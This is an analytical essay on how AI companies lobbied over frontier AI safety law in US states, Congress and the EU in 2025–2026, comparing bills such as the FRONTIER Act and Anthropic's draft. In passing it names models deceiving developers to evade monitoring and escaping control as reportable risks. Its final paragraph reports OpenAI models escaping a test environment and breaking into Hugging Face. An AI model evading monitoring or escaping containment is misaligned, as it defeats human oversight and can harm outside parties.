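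OpenAI's support for SB 813 in California appears consistent with its letters to Massachusetts a month earlier, which opposed requiring developers to undergo independent safety assessments. OpenAI described the California bill as a framework for such assessments, which would set out who may carry them out and how but would not itself require developers to undergo them. In its announcement supporting the bill, OpenAI also called on Congress to establish mandatory national rules.

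California's policy is still unsettled. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) counted the state among the governments that want mandatory AI audits, and said lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do and the pitfalls of the job. If legislators later make assessments under the framework compulsory, OpenAI's response will be much better evidence of the rules it wants than its endorsement.

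The bill on auditors matters more than it might seem to. The trade associations fought the Illinois audit, arguing that nobody had certified auditors, and Google made a similar complaint about evaluators. Standards for auditors would weaken that argument, which a company that only wanted to avoid outside checks would have reason to preserve.

OpenAI's positions in 2026 line up as follows:

| When | Proposal | What it would do | OpenAI's position |
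|---|---|---|---|
| April | Illinois SB 3444 | Limit lawsuits over mass harm | Supported |
| May | Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit against the company's own plan | Supported |
| August | Massachusetts Senate text | Outside evaluation of the models every 120 days | Opposed, and asked for the Illinois rule |
| September | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Framework for assessments, standards for auditors | Supported |

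OpenAI's record suggests that it accepts duties to write down its procedures and prove that it follows them, but resists state rules that let an evaluator beforehand or a court afterward decide whether those procedures were good enough. If it wanted the weakest possible rules, it would not have supported SB 315, and if it wanted only uniform rules, it would not have needed the liability shield in SB 3444. It may still accept an outside judgment from the federal government, as it says it would.

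### Whether matching laws set a low standard

Critics of reverse federalism say it spreads rules the companies are comfortable with. Politico describes the laws OpenAI favors as generally more permissive than safety advocates would like, with weak enforcement and little new liability. The privacy laws give reason for concern, because once many states have the same text, a legislator who proposes something stronger has to explain why one state should be different.

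The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights would rather have states act separately. It wants them to define what counts as an adequate safety plan, and expects that either a patchwork of state laws or a de facto national standard would eventually push Congress to pass a strong law. State rules similarly led carmakers to turn to Congress, but Vermont's food labeling law led to a far weaker federal rule.

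Defenders of matching state laws have a practical case. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that California's and New York's laws were so closely aligned that developers did not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. That removes the best argument for overriding state laws, but a state that goes much further might revive it and put the existing laws at risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

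Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither SB 53 nor RAISE specifies how officials should analyze the incident reports they receive, and it is unclear whether the states have the staff and knowledge to enforce the laws. Passing the same text in another state would not solve these problems. The outside evaluation in the Massachusetts text would let officials compare a company's own account with an independent one, a benefit Fowler does not mention when warning about confusion.

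The standard that states are asked to match has so far become stricter. Illinois added an audit requirement that California and New York had rejected, and OpenAI then put audits on its list of essential elements. If every state had copied SB 53 in 2025, that list would probably have had two items. OpenAI could also add evaluation to the list if Massachusetts enacts an evaluation requirement, because it would have to comply anyway and would have less to lose by asking other states to adopt the same rule.

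## What companies want from Congress

Congress could override the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single law. Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws four times since spring 2025, and the frontier developers have not always taken the same side.

| Attempt | What it would do to state laws | In favor | Against | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
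| Moratorium, 2025 | Freeze most of them for ten years | OpenAI, Google | Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Sue the states and withhold broadband money | White House | States, privacy groups | Stalled in the courts by June |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Freeze laws on AI development for three years | OpenAI and NetChoice, with reservations | Unions, consumer groups, many Democrats | FRONTIER Act took its place |
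| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new duties in three areas, with no end date | Six House sponsors, three from each party | Progressives who want stronger state laws to survive | Not passed, and lapses in January |

### Two attempts without a federal standard

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill offered no federal safety rules in their place. OpenAI and Google pushed for the freeze, and Anthropic opposed it. In a New York Times essay on June 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

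No state had a frontier safety law yet, but the freeze would have barred California, New York and Illinois until 2035 from enforcing the ones they later passed.

In the earlier example of two firms, the moratorium amounts to a federal rule at 0. If the states were heading for rules averaging 5, with a patchwork cost of 3, firm A, which wants a rule at 2, would lose 2 under the moratorium and 6 without it. Firm B, which wants a rule at 6, would lose 6 under the moratorium and 4 without it, so only A gains. Support for the moratorium is therefore fairly good evidence that a company prefers light rules, unless it expected Congress to add a real standard soon afterward.

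The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on July 1, 2025. Fewer senators opposed the freeze than that vote suggests, because senators who had championed it, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

President Trump then tried to get around Congress with a December 2025 executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some of the Commerce Department's $42.5 billion in broadband grants. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for preemption, but the order leaves state laws in force, so developers still have to comply with them.

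The White House's policy framework of March 2026 also said Congress should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A bill that followed this advice would have overridden state rules without giving any federal official the power to write new ones.

### A federal standard in exchange for preemption

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

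Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and require incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year.

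Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, though these groups objected to different parts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, told Roll Call (2026) that it generally supported the effort but wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that might expose trade secrets. Those changes would have kept the freeze on state laws and weakened the duties Trahan had obtained in return.

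OpenAI was more supportive. In his July essay, Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support," while conceding that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. He did not say which provisions he meant, so OpenAI may like the audits, or it may like the preemption and be willing to accept the audits.

On June 10, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and asked for mandatory independent tests of the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless the federal law was at least as rigorous as its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, which it published that week. The framework would let governments block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants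 governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Obernolte's office describes the bill as part of the larger framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

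The new bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, covering only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. But it has no end date. If the June draft had become law in January 2027, states could have legislated again in January 2030. Under the new bill, they would need another act of Congress.

In return, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose more on developers than any state does. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety plans and review them every year, whereas California lets companies set their own. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic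 risk. Fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a large developer that published its plan 30 days late could owe $30 million.

The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not negotiate changes before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to say how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to judge the plan. The Under Secretary could demand extra assessments at any time.

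A verifier is supposed to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. Suppose it expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that the model causes a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would not accept that trade-off on behalf of the potential victims. The result would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's rules for assessments.

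The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found that a model on sale posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that took effect as soon as the company received it, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too close. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. The provisional order would expire within 45 days, but the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order and renew that order repeatedly. Except for constitutional claims, the company could go to court only after the final order, and a judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who willfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

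Companies have reason to like one limit on this power, which is that no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though it could still impose them by citing a different reason.

States could no longer write rules in the three areas but would still have a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could sign up to receive companies' reports and sue under the federal act. States could also keep their generally applicable laws, probably including ordinary negligence law, and their rules on children's safety. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no whistleblower section. But whistleblower protection is not one of the three preempted subjects, so California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive.

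The bill has a little-noticed gap. Its duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. In May, CSIS counted only OpenAI and xAI above it. The preemption clause, however, protects any company that builds an AI model. A developer just under the threshold would have no duties under the federal act, and no state could require it to publish a safety plan or report incidents.

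The House has not voted on the bill, which LegiScan listed as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that committees had approved since the spring had reached the House floor. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and the new version may drop the feature companies want most because Trahan now wants a federal minimum.

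### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing a few congressional offices its own bill. Politico published the draft on October 16. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

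The numbers match the FRONTIER Act's, but the list of causes is shorter. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and some serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

The larger difference is that a federal court would decide whether to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask the court to do so and prove its case there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

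In the example of the model that helps with a biological weapon, an evaluator would again have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could take the model offline the day the alert arrived and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge first.

The draft would require developers to let outside evaluators assess their models and practices. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would preempt California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not child safety or civil rights laws. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures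 and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### Three texts against the state baseline

OpenAI's blueprint is a list of principles, not a bill, so it leaves open many questions that the other two texts settle. The table compares the texts on the eight features set out earlier, with the strongest state law in force or signed as the baseline. Its entries for the blueprint come from Lehane's summary, and those for the Anthropic draft come from the leaked version.

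| Feature | State baseline | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Company sets its own standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements | Safety framework and published risk assessments | Commerce may not define what counts as safe |
| Incident reports | 72 hours in New York | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Required, no deadline given | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
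| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | None | Required | No term reported |
| Compliance audit | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly for large developers | Required | Evaluators assess company practices |
| Independent evaluation | None | Licensed verifier, at least every six months | Federal testing, possibly voluntary | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Liability | Fines of up to $3 million in New York | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Prefers prevention to "accountability afterward" | No term reported |
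| Power to block a model | None in the frontier laws | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | Not addressed | Federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Preemption | Not applicable | Three subjects, no end date | State and federal efforts "reinforce one another" | Three subjects, plus state orders suspending a model |

The blueprint resembles Illinois's law with federal testing added. Its language on states is much softer than OpenAI's March 2025 request for relief from state bills. Lehane wrote that state laws "will not all be identical" and that lawmakers could build a national regime more easily by copying what large states had already done. He also wanted states to stay out of highly technical reviews, so the blueprint would still leave them little room to require independent evaluation.

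Anthropic's draft provides for independent evaluation and for blocking a model, which no state frontier law does. Critics who call the draft weak are comparing it with the FRONTIER Act or with laws that states may soon pass. The draft would also keep states from catching up, including Massachusetts, where Anthropic was backing a stronger bill at the time.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have put no similar text on the public record, so their positions on these federal bills are much harder to compare.

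### The dispute over the draft

Safety advocates who usually side with Anthropic attacked the draft within hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that evaluators who need no license would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This is plausible, because a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to hire an evaluator that never finds a problem. The FRONTIER Act would also let companies choose their verifier, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved proved too dangerous and the verifier had not warned about them.

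Licensing has a drawback that Bullock's argument omits. Whoever issues the licenses influences who may judge a company's models, and an administration with a grudge could use that influence against the company. A compromise would be to let the Commerce Department publish standards that evaluators must meet, with courts able to review its decisions.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He objected that it would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than he thinks, because the department would first have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore that. His stronger objection is that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law"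 to obtain a blocking order, because state courts could no longer suspend a model on these grounds.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, objected that the draft lacks any way to update the rules. She argued that a law that preempts the states should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time." This seems to be the most serious criticism. A weak evaluation rule would do limited damage if officials could tighten it in a year or two, but under the draft only Congress could do so, and it has not yet passed a general AI safety law.

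The critics also praised parts of the draft. Hashim thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules for AI companies and in how it handled the risks of models escaping containment and of AI automating AI research, so that models speed up the building of their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, later described the draft in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

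Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put the Advanced AI Framework into legislative language, as officials had asked, and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Some of Amodei's ideas were too new for the company to know whether it could turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it will settle for. No revised text had become public by early December.

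Mowshowitz's point about anchoring is correct but incomplete. A senator who has seen the draft knows that Anthropic can accept self-certified evaluators, whatever its essays ask for. But companies often ask for less than they want when they expect a hostile audience.

### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei asked for much more in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

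Two of these ideas go beyond the FRONTIER Act, which has no waiting period and does not station evaluators inside companies. The power to block training overlaps with the Act, since the Secretary's emergency orders could suspend a model's development. According to Reuters, the October draft dealt with blocking a model's release or use.

The waiting period is the most interesting proposal because it would slow the leading companies most. A company with the strongest models gains most from using them to build new ones. If an unreleased model doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, waiting 90 days to use it would set the company back about three months of ordinary research, while a rival without such a model would lose nothing.

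David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had accused Anthropic of the same thing the year before. The charge has some support here, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and incumbents that agree to slow down together could protect their lead. Evaluators and assessments would also burden smaller companies more. But the waiting period weakens the charge, since it would give slower rivals time to catch up.

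Critics of the October draft also worried about industry influence, but they feared that a company would weaken the rules that would bind it. The two charges cannot both be the main explanation of Anthropic's lobbying unless its aims changed between October and November. A bill that imposed duties only on the very largest developers would meet much of Sacks's objection without weakening any duty on Anthropic.

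### Each company against its own record

The first of the four tests is whether a company supports the same duty in every venue. Anthropic passes on the principle, since it asked for independent evaluation in both Massachusetts and Washington, but does worse on the details. The Massachusetts text would have the attorney general set standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's Washington proposal, evaluators would certify themselves and no official could set standards for them. If the Massachusetts bill had become law and Congress had then passed the October draft, Anthropic would have undone in Congress what it had won in Massachusetts.

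The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's condition in June that a federal law should displace state rules only if it was at least as rigorous as the company's own framework. Although Anthropic could argue that the draft was that framework in legal form, the framework supported government power to block dangerous deployments. The draft's version of that power is considerably weaker because the government would have to win a lawsuit first.

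One explanation is that Anthropic fears the executive branch. It was circulating the draft after its court fight with the Defense Department and the 19-day withdrawal of its two best models. The court that sided with Anthropic found the government's "broad punitive measures" likely unlawful, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

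The FRONTIER Act would not fully remove that fear. Under the Act, the Secretary could have required the June withdrawal through a provisional order, and it would have ended well within the 45 days when a company has almost no access to a court. Anthropic's demand for a judge is therefore understandable. LawAI took no firm view on whether the June directive was wise, but concluded that the directive made a federal statute urgent.

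But Anthropic's preference predates these quarrels. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, it already wanted the state to act before any harm occurred only in a few cases, including imminent catastrophe. The October draft applies much the same rule to the federal government. The events of 2026 may explain why the draft shuts out every other agency and denies the department any deference, but they do not explain why it allows action before harm in so few cases.

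Another explanation is that Anthropic asked for what it thought could pass. When it was circulating the draft, Republicans controlled Congress, and the White House had asked that no new rulemaking body be created. Letting evaluators certify themselves would fit that request because it requires no regulator. But three House Republicans, including Obernolte, had already sponsored a bill with licensing, rulemaking and emergency orders, so Anthropic was asking for less than some Republicans had publicly accepted. This weakens the explanation, though the bill had not advanced in the House, and the company may have known more than the public about why.

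Commercial interest could also explain the draft. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would dislike a law that let one official halt its main product overnight. This motive and the fear of arbitrary power lead to the same text, so the draft is not evidence for one over the other.

Newsquawk (2026) carried a headline, citing Punchbowl's sources, that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk's headline gave no details of the disagreements, and the details of the negotiation aren't public. The episode would support Anthropic's public statements if the company was holding out for stronger evaluations, but it would support the critics if Anthropic was holding out for court approval before any blocking order.

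OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws and Congress to set the standard. These positions can be reconciled, since both favor uniform rules and OpenAI can treat the state laws as a stopgap and a model for the federal standard. It is less clear whether OpenAI will accept a federal requirement for independent assessment. It opposed a state requirement in Massachusetts, arguing that such assessment was the federal government's job.

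The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier is the nearest federal equivalent. Lehane praised the June draft eight days before the sponsors introduced the bill, but he did not mention verifiers, and the blueprint gives the testing to CAISI. If the sponsors bring the bill back in January and OpenAI endorses the verifier, its argument in Massachusetts will look sincere. If OpenAI asks Congress to leave the verifier out and make CAISI's tests voluntary, it was probably objecting to the evaluation itself.

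## What companies sought from the European Union and other governments

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, so a company lobbying in Brussels can't object that it would have to follow several inconsistent laws, or that the subject belongs to a higher level of government. Its requests are therefore mostly about the duties the Act imposes. Outsiders can obtain many lobbying papers under EU rules on access to documents.

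### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The first draft of the Act, from 2021, sorted AI by use. It set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, including human oversight and a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the rules before it goes on sale. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. In 2022 member states and members of the European Parliament proposed amendments to cover these models.

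Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials that June, and in September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. TIME made the paper public after a freedom of information request (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

OpenAI mainly worried that the Act would treat all its models as high-risk by default. The member states' draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to think people might misuse the model. OpenAI pointed out that this discouraged developers from checking for misuse, because one that found customers breaking its rules by screening job applicants with the model would lose the exemption, while one that never checked would keep it. OpenAI proposed exempting developers that banned high-risk uses, regularly assessed misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it.

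The criticism was fair, and the proposed wording contained a real duty. But OpenAI said it already did what the wording required, so the change would have kept its models out of the high-risk category with little extra work.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose models if the developer bans high-risk uses and works to reduce misuse | These models have their own chapter, and a company that turns one into a high-risk system takes on the high-risk duties |
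| Drop a clause that made AI text and images high-risk if they could pass as authentic | No such clause; developers must mark AI-generated content |
| Let developers make safety updates without a new conformity assessment | No general exemption, but changes planned in the first assessment don't count |
| Leave out tools that only help draft job descriptions or exam questions | Hiring and education stay on the list, with an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions |

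OpenAI got most of what it wanted. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that "they got what they asked for" in the version Parliament approved in June 2023. The paper may not have caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar ones and some legislators thought the broad high-risk label would cover harmless uses.

OpenAI's paper seems inconsistent with its public statements. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. That month he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat. The paper and the licensing proposal are compatible if OpenAI thought GPT-3 was too weak to need a license. But a Commission official said OpenAI's staff had not explained "what good regulation should look like" in the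 2022 meeting, and the paper that followed mostly asked for narrower rules.

### The 2023 fight over foundation models

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models," large models that other companies adapt for many uses. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category. The text then went to closed negotiations among Parliament, the Commission and the member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) includes position papers that companies gave the Swedish government during these talks. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the papers it obtained are better evidence than its conclusions.

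Microsoft asked negotiators to "remove references to independent experts" and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. Meta sent a 134-page table that put its own wording for dozens of articles beside the three EU institutions' texts. Among other suggestions, the US government proposed that the experts checking these models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

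In October the negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable" models, which independent auditors would vet regularly. About ten developers would have qualified, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft wrote on October 13 that the Act should cover only the most capable models. A few days later Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, which it compared to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. The comparison partly weakens Google's argument, because carmakers must pass official crash tests before they can sell a car in Europe.

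Microsoft asked lawmakers to leave less capable models out of the rules, which also doesn't fit the theory that large companies want regulation to burden small rivals. The exemption would have spared start-ups, but also Microsoft's own smaller models.

European companies argued much of the case against the duties. The French start-up Mistral had opened a Brussels office that summer under Cédric O, a former French digital minister, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. O also helped organize a letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. France wanted a European rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had similar hopes for its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. In November, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, according to the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on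 future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish technical information about their models, and the governments wanted to give them leeway on sanctions, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported. Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting over the governments' resistance.

The two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the largest models have further duties, such as evaluation and incident reporting. The final Act does not include the independent auditors from the October plan. Huang reported for The Information that lawmakers also added exemptions after the three governments objected. The main one exempts openly published models from some of the paperwork, unless they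 are among the largest.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called the deal a major victory for the big technology companies, which seems too strong. The three governments had wanted self-regulation, but the Act contains binding duties with fines. Google wanted no top tier, but the Act has one. Microsoft came closest to its stated position, because the heavier duties apply only to the most capable models and the requirement for independent experts was dropped. In February 2024, two months after the deal, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American companies.

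Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between lobbyists and senior European Commission officials in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, and civil society had 12. The count shows who got access but not what they asked for.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a Code of Practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, and they published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before finishing in July 2025. Hundreds of companies, academics and advocacy groups could comment. The Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts, because the developers would have to follow the Code.

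Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the drafting process sidelined civil society and describes a private meeting between Google and the Commission in January 2025. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the report's claim that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on." Some extra access was reasonable, because developers know things about their models that the drafters needed to learn. The objection is stronger where companies used that access to argue for weaker duties without critics present.

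The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the third applies only to those with the most advanced ones. Under the safety chapter, a developer must:

1. Write a safety framework that states in advance which risks it will accept, and send it to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.
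2. Assess each model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if it isn't.
4. Use qualified outside evaluators, with the two exceptions described earlier.
5. Report the results to the AI Office, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

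The Code's deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death, so New York's 72-hour deadline falls within that range.

The Code restored part of the October 2023 plan. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but not to use outside evaluators, so the companies had a point when they argued that the Code went further than the law. But a voluntary code can do that, since a developer that dislikes it can comply with the Act some other way.

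### Who signed, and why

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

| Company | Decision in 2025 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | A workable way to meet EU rules and grow in Europe |
| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed | Hoped to give Europeans access to good AI tools, but feared the Act and the Code would slow development |
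| Microsoft | Signed | Wanted to be supportive, and welcomed the AI Office's contact with industry |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Supports AI safety, but thought the rest would hurt innovation and the copyright terms went too far |
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the Act |

Meta's Joel Kaplan announced that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that the Code would slow AI development in Europe and hold back European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

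A signature is stronger evidence than a letter of support because a signatory has to write the framework, pay for evaluations and show the results to a regulator. Signing also gives the regulator a detailed list to check the company against. In a letter, a company states what it would like others to enact, and it can write a different one next month.

The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of €10 billion, so its maximum fine is 3% of that, or €300 million. Suppose also that following the Code would cost €30 million, while proving compliance some other way would cost €20 million but raise the chance of the maximum fine by five percentage points. That extra risk has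 an expected cost of €15 million, so signing would save the developer €5 million on average, even if it thinks every duty in the Code is a mistake.

Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so signing also risked annoying the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed anyway, but because several companies signed in the same few weeks, none was likely to take the blame alone.

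xAI's decision is more informative than a full signature because it separates safety from copyright. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported the company's statement that it "supports AI safety." It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means, so it did not escape them. Its choice also fits Elon Musk's hesitant support for SB 1047. And it suggests that the other signatories could have left out the safety chapter and didn't.

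Meta's refusal to sign is good evidence of the opposite preference, since it gave up the benefits of signing. It is harder to tell which provision led Meta to refuse. The copyright chapter and the duty to consider how others might modify a model are both awkward for a company that publishes its models. Meta's stated complaint about scope would apply to either, and unlike xAI, Meta did not sign one chapter alone.

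### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). California's maximum fine for breaking a safety plan is $1 million.

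OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a defense of its European record, two days before the powers took effect. The company said it had "contributed to and endorsed" the Code, and called for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based." It had already been a signatory for a year, so the endorsement added no new commitment.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, described the office in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as very cooperative and said it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even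 recall AI models." Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

In one of the incidents, in July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

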